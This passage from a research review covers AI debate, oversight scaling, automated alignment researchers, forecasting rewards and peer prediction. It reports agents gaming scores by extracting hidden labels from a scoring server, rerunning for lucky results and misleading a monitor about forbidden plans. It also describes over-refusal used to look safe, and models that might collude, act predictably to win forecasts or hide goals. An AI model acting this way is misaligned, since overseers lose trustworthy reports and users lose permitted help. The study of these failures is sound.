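Results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Gemma-3-4B's, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most other changes were small or statistically uncertain. Comparing the stronger models with people is somewhat unfair, because the models already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve. Still, the results give developers reason to be cautious about using a weak model as a cheap substitute for a human judge.

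### How the gap between judge and debater matters

Engels measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system it oversees has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Engels compared each model's general rating with its separate ratings for each role in a game. In debate, models with higher general ratings judged more accurately but were hardly any better at misleading a judge. In a game where one model hid a backdoor in code and another looked for it, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender.

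An overseer whose general rating was 400 points below that of the system it supervised had an estimated success rate of 51.7 percent in debate, compared with 9 to 14 percent in the backdoor game and two others. However, a debate judge who picked one of the two sides at random would also be right about half the time. The rates in all four games fell further against stronger systems. The debaters had no training in persuasion, so their ratings may not stay flat under self-play. Engels also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, but capable models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

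### Debate without known answers

Nearly all the evidence from training comes from tasks with known answers. Researchers need those answers to measure whether debate works, but this leaves debate mostly untested on the questions it is meant for, where no one knows the answer. Kenton and colleagues did not need an answer key to notice that Bob won almost every round. A critic that misled the judge only on difficult problems would be much harder to notice. A judge can also work through a disputed step in mathematics, but when the dispute is about whether an experiment supports its conclusion, the judge may end up choosing the side that sounds more reasonable.

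Nobody has yet shown how well human judges do against debaters trained at length to persuade them. Carro and colleagues used debaters without such training, and Kenton and colleagues trained theirs against a model judge. Human judgments are also slow and expensive to collect, so developers would probably train a model to imitate them, and debaters could then exploit the model's mistakes as well as the humans' mistakes.

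| Verifier | Rests on ground truth | Holds up under optimisation | Scores unlimited new tasks | Measures what is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate before a model judge | No | Better than a judge alone, if the critic is restricted | Yes | What convinces the judge |
| Debate before a human judge | No | Untested over long training | No, because people's time is limited | What convinces the person |
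| Debate that ends in a machine check | Yes, for the final point | Untested; the check is sound, but the steps leading to it may not be | Only if the dispute narrows to something checkable | Truth of the final point, and of the whole claim if the steps are sound |

Debate works best when it narrows a large question to a small fact that the judge can check outside the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of two models arguing about a long piece of code. One says that a function returns the wrong value, and the other traces through the function to defend it. They end up disagreeing about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

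Debate also trains the debaters but not the judge. Kenton and colleagues' experiment produced a model that was better at mathematics and a critic that had learned what persuades one particular judge. To make Bob good at judging solutions, the researchers had to train it on the correct answers.

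## Can AI systems improve alignment methods by optimising a score?

Researchers designed debate for questions with no answer key, but some alignment research comes with a score, such as the performance gap recovered (PGR) by a training method, and AI agents can try one method after another to raise it. This is search against a metric rather than self-play, because people choose the problem, it doesn't get harder as the agents improve, and the agents' parameters never change. It is still relevant to self-play because a score that can guide this kind of search might also work as a training reward. Experiments with these agents therefore test whether alignment research has scores that are safe to optimise.

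### Nine agents and one score

In the study that produced a PGR of 0.97, Wen and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. The weak model, with 0.5 billion parameters, labelled which of two chat responses was better, and the strong model, with 4 billion, learned from these imperfect labels. Each copy wrote and ran its own training code without access to the correct labels. It sent the trained model's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR, and posted its findings to a shared forum.

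The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The two researchers who reached 0.23 only tuned four published methods, so the comparison doesn't show what they could have invented.

One of the discovered methods, which scored 0.68, has only two steps. The strong model first trains on the half of the examples whose labels the weak model was most confident about. It then trains on all the examples with smaller adjustments, so that the unreliable labels don't overwrite what it has learned. Another method, which scored 0.75, keeps half of the examples, favouring those whose labels match those of similar examples. It measures similarity using the strong model's internal representations.

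Wen and colleagues then tried two methods on new datasets, adjusting only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code.

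A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system improved results by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the trial used a method that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective. The trial therefore didn't test the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method they tried didn't work because they extracted the model's initial preferences too crudely.

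### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It ignored the weak model and told the strong model to choose that answer.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right.
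- Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used that model to train the next one.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time. If the PGR rose, the new prediction was correct, and if it fell, the old one was.

The agents used the last trick on only the five examples they were least sure about, but with enough submissions it would reveal the whole answer key. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to patch the environment, the agents found new ones. On mathematics and code, testing on harder problems didn't expose the tricks, because those problems had the same patterns.

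For this reason, Wen and colleagues ran the main search only on the chat data, which was harder to game. Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it caught. Even so, the 0.97 comes from a test set that the agents could consult as often as they liked. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the method works, because the agents had not optimised it on that dataset.

### Ten alignment failures

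*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read the literature and wrote down a method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) and received a score.

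The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For benchmark $b$, the share of the safety gap closed is

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

This is PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling and the untrained model as the baseline. The agents optimised the geometric mean over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \text{closed}(b)\right)^{1/n}$$

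A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent scored by the geometric mean therefore can't do well by exploiting a single benchmark.

| Failure | Behaviour | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
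| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
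| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

In its web summary, Anthropic also gives a figure of 85 percent for deception, which is an average over several runs.

The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract labels as the agents in the earlier study had. A monitoring model also read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. After the runs, a second round of monitoring found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the monitor about a forbidden plan (some attempts fit more than one category). Only one attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the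 top three for the alignment failure it targeted. The true number of cheating attempts may be higher, because the monitoring relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, although Anthropic's web summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. These methods still passed Chen and colleagues' capability check, which could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a more cautious title, and its abstract describes capability as "largely" preserved.

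### First attempts against the best of 150

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then implemented. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

The researchers couldn't revise their ideas because they never saw a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 tested methods. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The experiment shows that agents can produce better methods than an expert's untested proposal, at about $4 an hour in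 model use compared with $150 for a researcher. It didn't test whether they would beat an expert who could run experiments.

Starting from a researcher's idea also didn't help. Thirty runs that did so performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. However, all the agents had read the published literature, so they were already drawing on human ideas. For example, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a technique published in 2023.

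### Do higher scores mean better alignment?

To test this, Chen and colleagues used benchmarks the agents had never seen and Petri, an automated auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents a scenario intended to provoke a given kind of bad behaviour and converses with the target model. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used both to run the scenarios and to judge them. Petri's scenarios are new each time, so a model can't do well by memorising test questions, but the score still depends on a model's rating.

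The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark, and Petri scores improved for almost every failure. Results were similar on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. But the Petri improvements varied widely. For prompt injection, the top method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. For deception, where the search had closed 82 percent of the benchmark gap, the Petri score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way.

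Most of the later progress on the benchmarks also had little effect on Petri scores. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method already scored 2.5. For deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner, though the difference could be chance. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefits stop or just slow down. Still, the results are consistent with agents first fixing the behaviour and then increasingly fitting the benchmarks.

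Optimising one benchmark was less reliable. A team scored only on one prompt-injection test closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test, but its winning method closed only 2.0 percent on another and made results on a third worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method didn't generalise, but it also closed 69.4 percent of the gap on a fourth test, which they had used as the unseen benchmark in the main study. So a method can pass a single unseen benchmark and still fail on others. A larger experiment on jailbreaks supports their conclusion more clearly. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and on average their winning methods barely improved results on the other benchmarks.

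Another problem with optimising Petri directly is that it can reward over-refusal. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, scoring ten safety dimensions together. The best acceptable method scored 21.6 percent. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 percent but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed because of over-refusal. As in jailbreak training, refusing too much was an easy way to look safe, and only a separate check kept the highest-scoring method from being accepted.

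### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index. The early version had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 could only write or select training data, and the score came from a Petri audit covering ten failures.

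After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is promising because a developer might one day rely on a trusted model to align a more capable successor. But the agent chose the dataset using the same Petri score that the comparison uses, and there was no separate test. The released model's training also had to serve many purposes that Petri doesn't measure, so the small difference in score doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace that training.

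Anthropic describes the dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. Chen and colleagues instead compare it with published training recipes for open models, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Neither figure measures how efficiently the dataset produces a model that is safe overall. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

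### Choosing experiments

A fairer test of research skill would let people run experiments too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The person or model under test decided which experiments to run and how to interpret them, while a fixed AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the human baseline.

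The main measure is how much less computing the model needs than the expert:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here, $C(s)$ is the compute used to reach score $s$, the worse of the two final scores. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This comparison is much better evidence of superhuman performance than the one with one-shot ideas, although two or three experts per task may not include the best in the field.

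None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human submissions. Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In alignment research, an agent that mistakes a lucky run for progress could recommend a training method that does nothing.

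### Does the bottleneck move to designing evaluations?

Wen and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. The results so far fit this claim for problems that already have a good score to optimise. Agents produced ideas easily and didn't benefit from human starting points, and the tricks they used to game PGR all exploited the evaluation.

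Agents might also design evaluations. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method, and the models almost always built their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Both models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though the drop wasn't statistically significant with only four tasks. These experiments still had a hidden score, so Jaffe and Sherburn could check how well the models' tests predicted it.

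*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research usually lacks a score to optimise. Developers need to know whether a model will do something seriously harmful once deployed, but they can't safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results show. People may make systematic mistakes in those judgments, and agents trained on human approval would learn to produce research whose mistakes people don't notice.

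Bowkis and colleagues also warn that combining several tests adds little evidence if the tests share a blind spot, as with repeated checks of a single answer. This applies to the August study, where Claude models proposed the methods, monitored the agents and ran the audits.

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this problem. They originally wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but their revised version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The new wording is more accurate because some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and people still had to decide what to measure.

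Designing an evaluation for a known failure, such as obeying hidden instructions, means building varied tests and closing loopholes, which is hard but familiar work. If nobody has seen the failure yet, the designer must work out what evidence would reveal it, which is much of the alignment problem itself. Models also remain weaker than researchers at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals 60 percent of the time, while other researchers agreed an estimated 77 percent of the time.

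### How research scores do on the four conditions

| Score | Rests on ground truth | Holds up under optimisation | Scores unlimited new tasks | Measures what is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | Yes, where correct labels exist | Not without isolated labels and constant checks | Yes, given more labelled data | Learning from a weak supervisor on that data |
| Safety benchmarks | Partly, as some use a model's judgment | Better when agents must improve several at once | No | Known failures, in the forms tested |
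| Petri | No | Only with separate checks for over-refusal and other side effects | Yes | Behaviour that the judge recognises as bad |
| TasteVal's task scores | Yes | Fairly well, with audits | No, as each task took about 30 hours to build | Efficient progress on a given problem |

PGR comes closest to supporting self-play. A proposer could choose a weak model, a strong model and any dataset with reliable labels, then hide the labels. A solver could look for a training method that recovers the gap between the models, with the hidden labels as ground truth. The proposer would need a reward for choosing problems whose solutions transfer to other datasets, because the agents' methods often depended on features of one dataset.

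The compute required is a further obstacle. Bailey and colleagues' self-play run in Lean generated 6.3 million outputs. If each one took half an hour to test, as in the August study, testing them all would take a single GPU about 360 years. Research agents may need far fewer attempts, and a model that could predict results would make many of the tests unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess at an experiment's score and the best prediction that random variation allows. But if a developer used those predictions as the reward, the agents could learn to propose experiments that the predictor overrates, so the developer would still have to run some of the experiments.

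## Can predictions and statements of confidence be trained against what happens?

A model that predicts an experiment's result can learn whether it was right as soon as somebody runs the experiment. Many other forecasts take weeks or years to check, but they still have ground truth, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. To oversee an AI system, developers need forecasts of what it will do once people use it, and they need to know whether to believe a model that claims to be 90 percent sure.

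### Why honest probabilities score best

One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70 percent was right, so the reward has to favour honest probabilities over many forecasts. A proper scoring rule does this by giving forecasters the best average score when they report the probability they actually believe. The most common one is the Brier score,

$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance. A forecaster who states 70 percent scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. Stating 50 or 90 percent would average 0.25, and stating 100 percent would average 0.30. In general, if the event's true chance is $q$, the average score is

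$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The first term is zero only if $p$ equals $q$. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no choice of $p$ can reduce it.

Ordinary RLVR lacks this property because a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is highest on average when a model puts all its probability on a single option (*SanSi*, 2026). *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

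*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a remedy by Damani and colleagues. The model gives an answer and its confidence $p$, and earns

$$c - (p - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that has a chance $q$ of being right and reports it honestly earns $q^2$ on average, so it does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

The Brier score works here partly because it is bounded. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper but has no lower limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty, a model with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average for an honest attempt. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence.

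### Training on resolved questions

Developers avoid the wait by training on events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The outcomes are already known but don't appear in that text. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model this way. The model matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on accuracy and was much better calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

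In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 training questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these questions had a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on 302 later questions. When Chandak and colleagues used Damani's reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average under that reward, so the model had little incentive to guess. Adding a point for each correct answer reduced these non-answers to about 4 percent, without changing which stated confidence earned the highest average reward.

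The forecasting company Mantic reported a similar result in March 2026, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Training on about 10,000 questions raised GPT-OSS's score from 38.6 to 45.8, where 0 means always predicting 50 percent and 100 means perfect foresight. This put it slightly ahead of the best general models, but further training did not improve it. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test covered the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have learned about some test events indirectly.

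Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model on forecasts dated up to February 2026 and tested it on events from March to May. They also trained it to search for evidence, using a news archive that hid articles published after each forecast date. Each event supplied several training tasks, because the model forecast it on several dates. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. Other models forecast slightly better with articles found by the trained model than with articles found by the untrained model, but most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The trained model was still worse than the crowd on a prediction market, where people bet on events. It typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did, up from about half before training.

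Common RLVR methods can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule when they divide rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around that figure. Small differences between forecasts affect the Brier score about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the spread makes these effects equal, so training gives too little weight to cases where the event doesn't happen. The model's target moves from 80 percent to about 94 percent, according to Ye and colleagues' formula. In their experiments, this division made forecasts too extreme but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

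### Leaked answers

Training and testing a model on past events only work if the answers stay hidden from it. More than 40 percent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer. Training on the uncleaned questions made their model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. They removed the hints, took news from fixed monthly archives and showed the model only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date.

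Some leaks are harder to remove. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Later news will rarely mention the company, so questions generated from that news are unlikely to cover its future results. A question about a company's future results therefore hints that the company survived. Search engines can also leak outcomes through which articles they return, even when every article predates the event. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work reliably either, because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

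Even a small leak can greatly improve a score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the true outcome, which multiplies its Brier score by $(1-w)^2$. If the event happens and a leak has moved an honest forecast of 60 percent to 80 percent, halfway to the true outcome, the score improves from 0.16 to 0.04, three-quarters of the possible improvement.

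The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, and four still failed it. Models have more information about the period near their cutoff, so they forecast it better even without having seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another that couldn't have seen the answers.

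### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench avoids leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of these, from the company Cassi AI, the test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences between the questions that people and AI systems answered.

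In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals, and that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. Copying a market is a sensible way to forecast an election, but an overseer predicting an unreleased AI system's behaviour would have no market to copy.

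A newer comparison used human forecasts made in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This difference was far from statistically significant, and was down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The best AI systems are therefore about as good as top human forecasters, but there is little evidence that they are better.

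These results also don't show how much training on outcomes contributed. Cassi's system searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models. Mantic wrote in March that, as far as it knew, the most successful systems had used general models without special forecasting training.

### Why a model can't practise on new history

AlphaGo Zero could generate new games whenever it needed them, but a forecasting model can generate only questions, not the events that answer them. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on live questions by waiting for the real outcomes, in an experiment that covered eight consecutive days. Past events are faster to use, but each new model's training data usually covers more of them, which leaves fewer for training it to forecast. Many questions also depend on the same few events, so adding questions doesn't always add much information.

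Some forecasts can't be scored soon, such as one for 2050, and others may never be scored. A forecast of what would happen if a developer removed a safeguard can be scored only if the developer removes it. These forecasts often matter most for a decision, because people want to compare the options before choosing one.

A proposer would also need a different reward from Absolute Zero's. If it were rewarded for difficulty, it could choose coin flips and freak results, which are hard to predict but teach the solver nothing. It might be better to reward it for questions that a forecaster with more time or evidence answers much more accurately than the solver, since that would show there was something to learn.

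### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible before the outcome. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast must be wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into automatic tests. One rule requires that

$$F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \text{ and } Q)$$

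where $F$ is the model's forecast. A model that gives a bill a 50 percent chance of passing, and a court an 80 percent chance of striking it down if it passes, must give the combination 40 percent. Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts.

Models that did well on this rule also tended to forecast well, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Other rules were much less informative, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models do better at both tasks.

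The relationship between consistency and accuracy weakened when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The adjustment improved consistency on the rules it targeted, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes several of the consistency tests. Paleka and colleagues suggest training an adversary to find the checks that a forecaster will fail, which would be a form of self-play with an unlimited supply of tasks. This could remove contradictions, but it couldn't detect beliefs that are consistent but false.

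Training can also make forecasts more accurate but less consistent in some respects. *OpenForecaster*, the write-up of the project by Chandak and colleagues, reports that their model violated most consistency rules less after training. But its violations of the simplest rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, rose by 46 percent on the betting measure.

### Peer prediction

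Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is before and after reading another's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

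$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the estimate from 20 to 60 percent, the reward is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. The method assumes that someone who understands a problem can often anticipate the mistakes of people who don't, but that they can't anticipate a better answer than their own.

If the models share the same background beliefs, it is an equilibrium for them all to answer honestly, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided the pool is large and varied. Both results cover a model that deceives alone, but not models that collude.

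In their main experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well. However, the scores came from a group of four copies of one model, only one of which was told to deceive. The pairs were also fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether a model that kept training against the expert would learn to exploit it.

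Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can teach it to give the same answer to every question. Peer prediction should resist this failure, because an expert that already predicts the answer gains no information from seeing it, so the reward is zero. But an expert that hasn't learned to predict the answer could still reward the repetition. Peer prediction also can't detect a mistake that all the models share, and models trained on similar data probably share many.

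### Predicting what a model will do

Developers can check forecasts of an AI system's behaviour without the long wait, by asking how a model will respond to a scenario and then running it. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for computer programs, in which a model predicts how fast a program will run and earns reward once a machine has measured the speed. A proposer could write unlimited scenarios, and each would have an answer within minutes.

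| Signal | Rests on ground truth | Holds up under optimisation | Scores unlimited new tasks | Measures what is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past events | Yes | Yes, if no answers leak | No | Forecasting of events like those already resolved |
| Live events | Yes | Yes, unless the forecaster can influence them | No, and slowly | Forecasting of events that resolve soon |
| Consistency checks | No | No | Yes | Absence of contradictions |
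| Peer prediction | No | Untested over long training | Yes | Help in predicting other answers |
| A model's behaviour in tests | Yes | Yes, unless the forecaster can influence it | Yes | Prediction of behaviour in those tests |

The last row looks like the best candidate for self-play, but developers most need to predict rare and serious failures after release, and the Brier score gives little reward for doing so. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of deleting a user's files, a forecaster that puts the chance at zero scores on average only one-millionth of a point worse than one that gives the true probability. The logarithmic score penalises this mistake much more, but Mantic found that it made training less stable. Developers could instead build tests in which the failure is more common, though forecasts for such tests might not apply to ordinary use.

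A model that forecasts its own behaviour can also improve its average Brier score by acting more predictably, which reduces the term $q(1-q)$. That term is fixed when a forecaster can't affect the event. The model would earn a perfect score by predicting that it will cheat and then cheating every time.

### Calibration and honesty

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches results, and honest when it reports what it believes. An honest model can be badly calibrated because it overestimates its knowledge. A model can also be calibrated without being honest or useful. If 19 percent of events in a large set happen, a forecaster that says 19 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A model that knowingly gives wrong answers is also calibrated if it states zero confidence in them.

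Calibration training is still useful in practice. Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting model also became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, so users could discard its low-confidence answers. But a scoring rule rewards honesty only on questions that will eventually be scored. A model that could identify those questions could report its beliefs on them and lie on the rest, and its calibration record would not reveal the lies.

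Developers would especially like to trust a model's confidence when it denies having a hidden goal. They can't calculate how often such denials are true, because they rarely find out whether the model has one. Models with planted goals could provide some cases for training and testing where the answer is known, but a model might learn to describe planted goals accurately and still conceal one that nobody planted.

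## Does skill gained on checkable tasks carry over to tasks nobody can check?

Many oversight questions have no answer key, and no future event will settle them. One example is whether a safety plan overlooks a danger that hasn't appeared yet. But people who learn to reason carefully in one field often reason better in others, and the same might be true of models. If so, developers could train a model by self-play on proofs, programs, planted flaws and forecasts, then ask it to assess safety plans without needing a verifier for that task. If judgment doesn't transfer, self-play can exceed human performance only on oversight tasks that have strong verifiers.

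Test-Time Self-Play showed that a model got better at a programming problem that had no verifier by practising on similar problems that Python could check. This may not carry over to writing a safety plan, which is much less similar to the problems Python can check.

### Research with and without a score

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text or its score on an honesty test. In ordinary empirical science, which rarely has a single number to improve, scientists have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating this kind of work, and he expects much alignment research to resemble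 it.

Conceptual research, as he uses the term, has neither experiments nor proofs to settle disputes. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, but they never find out whether it was right. His examples include philosophy and futurism, and in alignment, identifying new threats and making the overall case that a system is safe. People still disagree about such questions after long debate, so their approval is weak evidence that an answer is right.

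Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check its contents or look into who wrote it and how. People can often safely assume that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but developers have less evidence of this kind about an AI system. The less they can learn from its output, the more they need to know about how its behaviour generalises from work they can check to work they can't. They can study this by running behavioural experiments and examining the model's internals, though a model trying to mislead them could distort the evidence.

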